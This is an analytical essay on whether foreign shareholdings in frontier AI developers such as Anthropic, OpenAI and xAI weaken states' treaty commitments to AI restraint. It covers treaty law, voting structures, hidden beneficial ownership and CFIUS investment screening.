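# Foreign shareholders in frontier AI developers and the limits of national treaty commitments

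## What does it mean for a state to promise restraint on a company's behalf?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, are examples. They are private businesses funded partly by foreign technology firms and government-owned funds in the Gulf and Singapore. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, members of the public abroad can also buy its shares.

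Governments have begun to discuss restraint, meaning a limit on the training, capability, release or use of AI models that a government accepts by agreement with other governments. The company developing the models has to carry out the government's promise, and foreigners own part of the company. Other governments may reasonably wonder whether this makes the promise less reliable. The home state is the country where a developer has its legal seat and does its main work. An investor state is a country whose government, companies or citizens hold shares in a developer based elsewhere.

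### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 contains most of the rules on how treaties work. The United States has never ratified it but treats much of it as binding custom.

A state usually has to do more than sign a treaty to become a party to it. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state that has given its binding consent to a treaty, once the treaty has taken effect for that state. A state often gives this consent after signing, by ratifying the treaty following a vote at home. Every other state is a "third State". A company is neither, because both definitions cover only states.

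Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges the parties to a treaty to perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a party from invoking "the provisions of its internal law" to excuse a failure to perform. Article 46 makes one narrow exception, for a state whose consent plainly broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties.

If the United States joined a treaty that capped the size of training runs and OpenAI exceeded the cap, the other parties would have a complaint under the treaty against the United States, but not against OpenAI. The United States could not excuse the breach by saying that Congress had failed to pass a statute, that a court had struck the statute down, or that a shareholder in Doha had objected. Foreign ownership therefore does not reduce the home state's duty. It could affect only whether that state is able and willing to fulfill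 it.

To keep its promise, the home state must turn the international limit into a domestic rule that applies to the company, through its legislature or regulators, with inspectors to detect breaches and penalties to deter them. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and often an Act of Congress as well before a court will enforce it against a private firm. Most of the risk to the other parties lies in this domestic step. A valid legal complaint would do little to help them once a model has been built, so they have good reason to ask beforehand what the home state could make its developers do.

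Evidence in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that in mid-2026 it was unclear what such a promise would mean for the United States. A June 2026 executive order rejected licensing of frontier models and created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, after reports that users could bypass its safeguards. Officials, cloud providers and Anthropic seem to have improvised that decision, and nobody could identify a settled authority for it. A government in that position would struggle to keep a promise of restraint even if all its developers' shareholders were American.

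Older arms treaties mostly avoided the problem, because the thing they limited belonged to governments. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battle fleets. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), allowed replacement battleships up to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers also agreed to abandon their existing programmes for building such ships. A government could keep most of these commitments by not ordering battleships, because private yards built many warships but would not start a 35,000-ton battleship without a buyer.

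A frontier developer raises money from investors and sells to businesses and the public, so it doesn't need a government order to train its next model. It will do so unless somebody stops it. A home state that promises restraint must therefore take action against a company that would rather keep going.

The naval negotiators saw one way that private industry and foreign money could undo their work, which was that a shipyard in Britain or America might build warships for a government outside the treaty. They therefore applied the size limits to those ships too, and required each power to report the dates of the contract and the keel-laying. This is the closest the 1922 treaty comes to addressing foreign shareholders, although a shareholder ordinarily receives only money, while a foreign customer receives the ship itself.

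### What a shareholder has

Three of the rights that come with a share in a company matter here. The first is a claim on profits, through dividends if the company pays them and a part of the proceeds if somebody buys the company. The second is usually a vote to elect the directors and approve large changes such as a merger. The third is some access to information, which ranges from the annual accounts that ordinary shareholders receive to the board seats and regular private briefings that large investors negotiate.

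Lawyers can separate the rights in this bundle. A non-voting share carries a claim on profits but no general vote. An investor with a small stake may have a board seat, while one with a much larger stake may have none. Some shares can also carry more votes than others. Suppose a company has 100 million shares. The founders hold 10 million with ten votes each, and outside investors hold 90 million with one vote each. The founders own a tenth of the company but cast 100 million of its 190 million votes, or about 53 per cent. Even if foreign funds bought all the other shares, the founders could still outvote them in every ordinary vote.

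Owning a company is separate from controlling it, which means being able to decide what it does. Shareholders are only one of the groups that may have control. Managers make most day-to-day decisions, and a government can have a good deal of control without owning anything. The Cairo Review's essay describes how Beijing steers its private AI companies through model registration, cybersecurity reviews and the allocation of computing power, with little need to seize them. It also predicts that leading American developers will stay in private hands while the government increasingly treats them like defence contractors.

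Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), is more worried about the owners. She points out that the final beneficiaries of a shareholding are often hard to trace, because money passes through holding companies and private equity firms that don't have to name their own investors. An American fund might therefore be investing a foreign government's money. But she also notes that investing in a company doesn't necessarily give foreigners access to its technology, because American law may bar the company from sharing controlled technology with them. If that restriction is effective, even a large foreign stake is mostly a claim on profits.

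### Four ways in which foreign ownership could weaken a promise

People often worry about foreign shareholders for different reasons, and a fact that supports one may be irrelevant to another. Four distinct concerns are that the home state might have less legal power over the company, might face worse consequences for using that power, might lack the political will to use it, or might drive the work abroad by using it.

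In each case the fair comparison is with the same developer under wholly domestic ownership. A halt to training costs an American pension fund as much per share as it costs a fund in Doha, and both would prefer to avoid it. A private company can also defy its own government without foreign help. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, and the company sued. Rostoum discusses this dispute alongside foreign capital, but she does not trace the refusal to a foreign investor, and it appears to have been a decision by Anthropic's own leadership.

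A state's legal power over a company would be in question if a shareholder's nationality put the company, or some of its decisions, beyond the reach of the home state's law, or if a foreign shareholder had a right to block the company from complying. Evidence of this would be a statute, treaty clause, shareholder agreement or court judgment under which a valid order to a domestic company failed because of who owned it. The confusion over Fable 5 concerned which American body had authority over a release and did not involve anyone's shareholding, so it is not evidence of this kind.

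A government may have all the power it needs but find it expensive to use. Some treaties let a foreign investor claim damages directly from a government through investor-state arbitration, and domestic shareholders generally have no equivalent. An investor state could also retaliate by pulling money out of other projects. An investor's threat to sue is weak evidence that cost is a real obstacle. Much stronger evidence would be an investment treaty in force between the home state and the investor state that covers shares of this kind, together with awards in comparable cases large enough to worry a finance ministry.

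Political will is the hardest of the four to observe. Officials who want an investor state's money might decline to promise restraint, or might promise it and then enforce it slackly. Rostoum puts foreign investment commitments to the United States since 2025 at $10.5 trillion, with $5.3 trillion of that from foreign governments, including $1.4 trillion from the United Arab Emirates and $1.2 trillion from Qatar. These figures show a motive and little else. They cover chip factories, energy and cloud computing, and she warns that some of the money may never arrive. Better evidence would be a case in which a government softened its position after an investor state pressed it to, and would probably have held firm otherwise. It is difficult to prove that a government would have held firm, because developers and their domestic investors lobby for the same thing.

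Escape differs from the other three in that it can happen even if the home state passes the law, enforces it and pays whatever that costs. The forbidden training run takes place in a country outside the treaty. The investor state would need computing power, skilled staff and perhaps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Evidence of escape would include people, chips or weights moving to investor states, together with signs that the shareholding helped. A rich government can hire engineers and build data centres without owning shares in OpenAI, so the worry is specific to shareholders only if the stake comes with access, or with a working partnership that makes the move easier.

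The four problems need different remedies. A state that bans foreign shareholders from voting could still face arbitration claims from them, and a waiver of those claims would not keep a data centre in the country.

### What governments and companies had promised by December 2026

The most prominent recent promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which came out of French President Emmanuel Macron's meeting with about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list was open to additions, and a day later the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*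 (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The wording also varied. "Verification" is among the urgent priorities in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in the Dutch version, but is absent from the Canadian one. Treaty negotiators fix a single authentic text because they expect their governments to argue over its words later. Nobody seems to have expected such arguments over this document, which the Dutch government filed as a "diplomatic statement".

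The developers who signed undertook to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The shutdown commitment comes closest to restraint, but the developers did not promise to use these mechanisms at any particular point. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, noted that there were no shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so their obligations depend on each authority's standards and are empty where there are none.

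The missing signatures matter at least as much. The United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Mistral AI and its home state, France, both signed, as did Cohere and Canada. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but their home state did not.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, can speak for their companies, but their signatures do not commit the United States to anything. Under Article 7 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, as reproduced by the International Law Commission, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent a state at every step of concluding a treaty by virtue of their office. Ambassadors and accredited delegates can do so only when adopting a text, and anyone else generally needs formal authority from the state.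 If either company dropped its Paris undertakings, France would have no claim against the United States, which would have no duty to intervene.

Ownership affects a company's pledge more than a state's. A company's pledge lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to, and shareholders with enough votes can replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive who signed it. A statute applies to the company whoever owns it. The influence of foreign shareholders is therefore a greater concern under voluntary pledges, which are most of what exists today, than under a treaty backed by domestic law.

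The United States had also declined to sign a statement at the earlier Paris summit, in February 2025. The United Kingdom declined too, while France, China, India and dozens of others signed, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A week after the Paris Call, the United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, described as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all investor states, also signed. The declaration thus bears on escape, since it concerns where technology goes, but it does not limit what American developers may build at home.

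Companies have continued to make pledges. On 4 December 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that a British foundation drafted after King Charles III met the industry in Scotland. The signatories LaCasse names are all companies, and Google is a new name compared with Paris.

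EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the prime minister's proposal for a Manchester Compact during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, with provisions on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government intends to seek that agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. This order is normal in diplomacy, but it means Britain's partners would have to judge its promise before they could see the law that is supposed to make British developers keep it.

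## Who are the foreign shareholders, and what can they decide?

Foreign governments and companies have put tens of billions of dollars into frontier developers, but the known investors have little formal say in how those developers are run. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, owns about 13 per cent of OpenAI, the largest disclosed foreign stake in an American frontier developer. However, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. At Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, seven co-founders and a trust can elect every director between them.

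### The known stakes

Before a company lists on a stock exchange, it usually raises money in funding rounds, in which several investors buy new shares at one agreed price. It then announces the total raised, the company's valuation at that price, and the names of the main investors, but it seldom discloses how much each invested.

Even when the sum invested is known, the size of the stake can't be calculated without the valuation. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic 2025), so a billion dollars bought about 0.55 per cent of the company. In a later round, at a valuation of $965 billion, it bought about 0.1 per cent. The table therefore lists sums and percentages separately, and "undisclosed" marks a figure missing from the public announcements.

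| Developer | Holder | Country and type of owner | Sum invested | Share owned | Voting rights | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC | Singapore, state | Undisclosed; co-led a $30bn round | Undisclosed | If Class A, part of a shared 49.9% | Feb 2026 |
| Anthropic | Temasek | Singapore, state | Undisclosed; joined the $30bn round | Undisclosed | If Class A, part of a shared 49.9% | Feb 2026 |
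| Anthropic | QIA | Qatar, state | Undisclosed; joined the $13bn and $30bn rounds | Undisclosed | If Class A, part of a shared 49.9% | Feb 2026 |
| Anthropic | MGX | United Arab Emirates, state-backed | Undisclosed; paper gain of about $20bn | Undisclosed | If Class A, part of a shared 49.9% | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners | Taiwan, subsidiary of a listed company | Part of a $26bn sale | Undisclosed | None on general matters | Nov 2026 |
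| OpenAI | SoftBank | Japan, listed company | $64.6bn, including sums then still to be paid | About 13% | Cannot appoint directors | Feb 2026 |
| OpenAI | MGX | United Arab Emirates, state-backed | Undisclosed; co-led a $122bn round | Undisclosed | Cannot appoint directors | 2026 |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Humain | Saudi Arabia, state | $3bn, paid into xAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Feb 2026 |
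| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | QIA and MGX | Qatar, state; United Arab Emirates, state-backed | Undisclosed; joined xAI's $20bn round | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Jan 2026 |
| Mistral AI | ASML | Netherlands, listed company | €1.3bn | About 11% | Advisory seat on the strategic committee | Sept 2025 |
| Zhipu | Prosperity7, a fund of Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia, majority state-owned | Undisclosed; joined a round of about $400m | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2024 |

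The size of each funding round limits how large some of the undisclosed holdings can be. Anthropic sold 7.9 per cent of the company in its $30 billion round, at a valuation of $380 billion. It sold 7.1 per cent in the September 2025 round and 6.7 per cent in a later $65 billion round. After dilution by later rounds, the three together placed roughly a fifth of Anthropic with dozens of investors, many of them American. The Gulf and Singaporean funds therefore can't have bought a controlling stake in these rounds, even acting together.

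Foreign investors could have bought more shares from earlier shareholders. In March 2024 the administrators of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange that had owned nearly 8 per cent of Anthropic, agreed to sell about $500 million of its shares to a company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. CNBC reported at the time that these shares had no votes. The administrators were selling to repay FTX's creditors, so a foreign government gained a stake in a frontier developer that had not chosen it as an investor.

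The Saudi and Qatari stakes in xAI, which develops the Grok models, shrank in percentage terms when SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. The share exchange valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, had just invested $3 billion in xAI. At the merger price, that was about 1.2 per cent of xAI, or about 0.24 per cent of the combined company. SpaceX's later stock market listing would have diluted Humain's stake further.

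Developers outside the United States, such as Mistral and Zhipu, also have foreign shareholders. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, led Mistral's September 2025 round. Its seat on Mistral's strategic committee lets it advise on strategy and technology, which is more access than most of the larger investors in American developers are known to have. The Netherlands and France both signed the Paris Call, so the investor state had accepted the same undertakings as the home state. Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, was valued at about $3 billion when Prosperity7 invested, so the investors in that round together bought around 13 per cent of the company. Zhipu has since listed in Hong Kong, where foreigners can buy its shares.

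### MGX and its stakes in three rivals

MGX is the clearest case of one foreign investor backing several competing American developers. Abu Dhabi launched it in 2024 to invest in AI, with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as founding partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also chairs G42 and is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. Given these ties, MGX is unlikely to invest only for returns, although most of what it has done publicly is consistent with seeking good returns.

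According to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), MGX already held Anthropic shares when it co-led the company's $30 billion round. It then joined the $65 billion round and bought more shares in the listing. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in that company, joined xAI's $20 billion round, and has invested in SpaceX.

An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Anthropic stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion, the profit MGX would make if it sold at the 19 November closing price of $97.17 a share. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). That fall of 8.5 per cent would have taken at least $1.7 billion off the gain.

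The reported gain allows a rough estimate of MGX's stake. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) equated 846.8 million shares with about 5 per cent of Anthropic, which implies some 17 billion shares before the offering and about 18 billion after it. At $97.17 each, the company was worth around $1.8 trillion. A holding with a $20 billion gain must be worth more than $20 billion, so MGX probably has more than 1 per cent. If it had bought all its shares at the price of the $965 billion round, the same gain would imply nearly 3 per cent. MGX bought some of its shares for less than that and some at the higher listing price, so a stake between 1 and 3 per cent seems likely.

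MGX has also closed its first fund with $49 billion in commitments, partly from outside investors. The total was $4 billion above target, and the fund had already invested in 14 companies. The manager of such a fund normally decides how to vote its shares, while the outside investors receive part of the profit. Some of the profit from a stake that appears to be Emirati may therefore go to people in other countries.

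MGX has an unusual interest in limits on AI training because it owns shares in three rivals, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If the United States halted only Anthropic's training, some customers would move to OpenAI or xAI, and MGX would recover part of its loss through its shares in them. A treaty that restrained all three would remove this hedge. But a shareholder in all three also gains little when one of them spends billions to overtake another, so a common limit might save MGX money. It isn't clear which consideration would matter more to MGX, and its stakes are too small for it to decide the matter by voting.

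MGX also has business ties to developers apart from its shareholdings. It and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers, and it plans a campus in France with Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. The campus could reach 3 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Mistral would get priority access. A developer that needs such data centres may listen more closely to their owners than to a shareholder with 1 per cent of its stock.

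### What Anthropic's shareholders can vote on

The final prospectus of November 2026 gave one share to Anthropic's founders that outvotes every ordinary shareholder combined. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary version filed on 26 October, had set out five classes of common stock:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
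| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Shareholders as a whole decide matters put to them in the general vote, and they fill three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, though Zinner notes that one of these appointments needs an additional approval. The trust's power is separate from the general vote, so nobody can gain it by buying Class A shares.

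A sovereign wealth fund that bought 5 per cent of all the Class A shares would have about 2.5 per cent of the general vote, because Class A as a whole carries 49.9 per cent. The founders could outvote the fund on the three seats open to shareholders even if every other Class A holder sided with it, and it would have no vote on the other four. About two-thirds of Anthropic's shares appear to be Class A, so at the closing price on 20 November the stake would have cost more than $50 billion, which is more than the whole of MGX's first fund.

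Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders do. The sovereign fund's 2.5 per cent of the vote would then effectively become 5 per cent, because a twentieth of the founders' 50.1 per cent would follow the fund's vote. A close vote among outside shareholders could then matter a good deal, but it would still concern only three seats.

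A more lasting change would come if the founders left. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters report, lists resignation, death, selling too many shares and removal for cause as ways a founder can lose membership of the company that holds Class F. According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears once the number of founders remaining, out of seven, has been below three for 90 days. A 5 per cent holder of Class A would then have 5 per cent of the general vote permanently. This matters because treaties can last for decades. Anthropic has prepared for it by providing that its directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes, so shareholders could replace only part of the board in any one year. The trust's Class T share does not expire.

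Anthropic's largest outside shareholders are American companies, and they hold Class N shares. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent after the listing, not counting the underwriters' extra shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported that Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to as much as 23.8 per cent if it converted them all.

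Class N shares carry no votes, but they generally convert to voting Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its 14.6 per cent to a sovereign wealth fund, the fund would own about 18 per cent of the enlarged Class A and have around 9 per cent of the general vote. The fund still could not elect a director against the founders. A government reassured by the fact that today's partners hold non-voting shares would need to watch for such sales.

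TSMC Partners, the investment arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, was the only foreign buyer among the seven companies in the $26 billion private sale of Class N shares. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. TSMC Partners, Micron and Microsoft together paid the remaining $2.5 billion or so, for less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic.

Some suppliers have more influence through contracts than through shares. Zinner describes terms governing when Anthropic can draw on promised financing, which deliveries unlock further payments, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. He adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has pressured the company. Even so, a complete account of influence at a frontier developer would have to include its creditors and landlords.

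Investors lost some of their power when Anthropic listed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company as of early October, when holders of voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Certain share issues triggered protections against dilution unless she approved them, and a separate, unpublished agreement on investors' rights probably gave her further powers. After the listing, holders of the founders' share and Class A shares fill that seat. American securities rules also restrict a listed company from giving important information to some investors before others, unless the recipients agree to keep it confidential.

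These votes would not normally concern a particular training run, because Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law leaves such decisions to the board and executives. A shareholder who wanted Anthropic to break a pledge or delay complying with a new law would generally have to persuade them or replace them.

### Can investors overrule the trust?

To replace them, shareholders would have to defeat the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms. One trustee is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. One of the five seats was empty when Anthropic published its final prospectus.

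The trust's power is easy to overstate. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions can be accurate if the trust acts mainly through the directors it elects. According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing required it to warn the trust before certain steps, including transferring a sufficiently capable model, presumably so that the directors the trust had elected could intervene.

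Under the original terms of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later reported the voting thresholds from an earlier charter, but found that most questions about the trust remained open. Fortune (June 2026) still described the power of a supermajority of investors to end the arrangement as a key difference between Anthropic and OpenAI.

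By October, shareholders' power over the trust had become less clear. In the charter then in force, loops found no clause that let shareholders override the trust, and guessed that any power to dissolve it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes.

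After the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, probably help make this possible. If so, that power, which once belonged to investors in general, has largely passed to people who work at the company.

If the decision went to the general vote, foreign shareholders could not carry it by themselves, because all Class A holders together would have only 49.9 per cent of the vote. A rule that counted each class separately could give large outside holders more weight, perhaps enough to block a change. But the published accounts of the new structure describe no way for foreign funds to remove the trust on their own. Anthropic's founders are best placed to override a trust that insisted on caution, and they could do so whoever owned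 the other shares.

Foreign shareholders would keep one ordinary legal power, the right to sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public purpose. Delaware lets shareholders in a listed company of this type sue to enforce that duty if they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Any sovereign wealth fund could afford $2 million, but it would have to persuade a judge that the directors had struck the balance improperly, which is much harder than casting a vote.

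### Large shareholders at OpenAI and SpaceX

SoftBank owns 13 per cent of OpenAI, but this gives it less influence than it would have if shareholders elected the board. Since OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the directors of the business and can remove them. The Foundation has this right even though its stake was not the largest at the time of the reorganisation, when it held about 26 per cent and Microsoft about 27 per cent.

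SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is better evidence of foreign influence than any vote. When SoftBank agreed in early 2025 to lead a $40 billion round, the terms allowed it to cut its commitment sharply if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of the year. OpenAI reorganised in time. It had wanted to do so anyway, so SoftBank's terms were not the only cause, but a foreign investor had attached a large financial penalty to a decision about who controls a frontier developer. SoftBank could do this because OpenAI needed the money. An investor that disliked a voluntary pledge could use the same method for as long as the developer depended on its next payment.

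OpenAI's structure could also change again. The reorganisation depended on agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. One critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the deal if its structure made it harder to list at a good price. Varghese reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for possible listings when MGX's directors reviewed their investments in October 2026. New public shareholders, including foreign ones, might add to the pressure on OpenAI to ask for changes, but American officials would have to agree to them.

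SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to a Reuters article reposted by Ya Libnan, whereas at Anthropic at least four founders have to agree before they can direct their controlling share. The Gulf investors who came in through xAI are now minor shareholders in a rocket, satellite and AI company. If Qatar or Saudi Arabia wanted to change how SpaceX trains its models, they would have a far better chance by talking to Musk than by buying another 0.2 per cent of the company.

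### Shareholders whose names do not appear

The table covers investors that have made themselves known. The beneficiaries of other investments may be untraceable, as Elly Rostoum warns in her essay for CEPA. A company's register of shareholders often names someone other than a share's beneficial owner, the person or government that ultimately profits from it.

When a private company's share register doesn't show a foreign investor, the usual reason is a special-purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that exists only to hold one investment. Suppose an American venture fund owns 2 per cent of a developer through such a vehicle, and a Cayman Islands partnership supplied 30 per cent of the vehicle's money. If a Gulf government is the only investor in that partnership, it has an economic interest of 0.6 per cent in the developer, but the developer's register shows only the American vehicle.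 The managers of each entity in the chain may know only who invested in it directly.

Developers have struggled to police who holds their shares. In August 2025 OpenAI warned the public about firms that offered exposure to its shares through special-purpose vehicles without its permission. That year the US Treasury also exempted American companies from having to report their beneficial owners to the government, which removed one means of tracing owners.

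Hidden ownership usually brings less control than open ownership. In the example, the manager of the American fund casts the votes, and the Gulf government may not even have the right to ask how. The government would have more control if a private agreement gave it a say, or if the manager depended so heavily on the government's money that no agreement was necessary. Outsiders would find either very hard to detect.

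After a company lists, brokers and central depositories hold most of its shares on behalf of clients. An investor with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares in an American listed company must normally identify itself publicly. At Anthropic a stake of that size is worth more than $50 billion, and the rule does not cover non-voting shares. Large investment managers, including some sovereign funds, also file quarterly lists of their American shares. These lists name only the manager, so a government that invested through several private managers would not appear in them. Several states could therefore each own billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic without the public knowing.

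SpaceX is the best-documented example, because a lawsuit in Delaware produced sworn testimony about its investors. ProPublica reported in 2025 that a Chinese company, Leo Group, had arranged to invest $50 million in SpaceX in 2021 through an American fund manager, Iqbaljit Kahlon. The deal collapsed after Leo disclosed it in China and SpaceX found out. Kahlon testified that SpaceX had other Chinese investors, some of whom were listed directly as shareholders. His testimony is somewhat credible because he had dealt with the company's shares for years, although he was a party to the case.

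The testimony predates the merger with xAI, and $50 million is tiny for a company of SpaceX's size. Still, the testimony is good evidence that investors from a rival power sought, and in some cases apparently obtained, an economic interest in a major American defence contractor without the public knowing. There is no sign in the reported testimony that they had votes or access to technology.

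## What can investment screening stop, and what does it leave alone?

Investment screening is a government's review of foreign investments in domestic companies. American screening can keep a foreign state from acquiring control, a board seat or inside technical knowledge at a frontier developer, and it can force a sale years after the purchase. Screening gives the government no general power over which models the developer trains. Many of the Gulf and Singaporean holdings in American developers probably escape review, provided they came with no board role or access to inside technical knowledge.

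### How CFIUS reviews a deal

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which includes several federal departments. President Gerald Ford created it in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. In 1988 Congress added section 721 to the Defense Production Act, which let the president block a foreign takeover on national security grounds. For the next thirty years, the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of an American business.

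According to the US Treasury, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 gave the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States jurisdiction over four more kinds of transaction: certain property deals, non-controlling investments in sensitive businesses, changes in an existing investor's rights, and arrangements designed to evade review. Because changes in rights are covered, a fund that bought a purely financial stake in 2025 comes under the committee's jurisdiction if it negotiates a board seat in 2027.

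*§ 800.208 Control*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the holder uses it. These matters include moving or closing research facilities, approving the budget, choosing new lines of business and breaking significant contracts. No fixed percentage of votes determines control. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7 per cent of the votes and a right to terminate the company's significant contracts has control, while an investor with 13 per cent, one board seat out of seven and the usual protections for minority shareholders does not.

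A shareholder with a contractual right to stop a developer from complying with a treaty would very likely have control in this sense, so CFIUS could review the deal that created the right. Influence that falls short of a right is harder for CFIUS to review. SoftBank had the option to cut its funding if OpenAI failed to reorganise. That put pressure on OpenAI over a decision on the regulation's list, but OpenAI still made the decision.

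Several foreign investors can also jointly control a company. In the regulation's example, five unrelated foreign investors together own half the votes, and they control the company only if they have an arrangement, even an informal one, to vote as a bloc. Gulf funds often join the same funding rounds. That alone is not an arrangement to act together, but an understanding among them about how to vote on a treaty might be.

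The 2018 reform's main addition was the covered investment, which can be any size. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* reproduces the definition. The target must be a "TID US business", one that deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get material technical information that is not public, a seat or observer on the board (or the right to nominate a director), or a say beyond voting its shares in certain sensitive decisions, such as how the company develops or releases a critical technology. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt.

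Most CFIUS filings are voluntary. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains why investors file anyway. A cleared deal has a "safe harbor" from later interference, while the committee can review an unreported one at any time and order changes or a sale. If the United States joined a treaty in 2030, officials could still examine a covered stake from 2026 that nobody had reported. They generally could not reopen one that CFIUS had cleared, unless the parties had misled the committee or broken its conditions, or the investor was gaining new rights.

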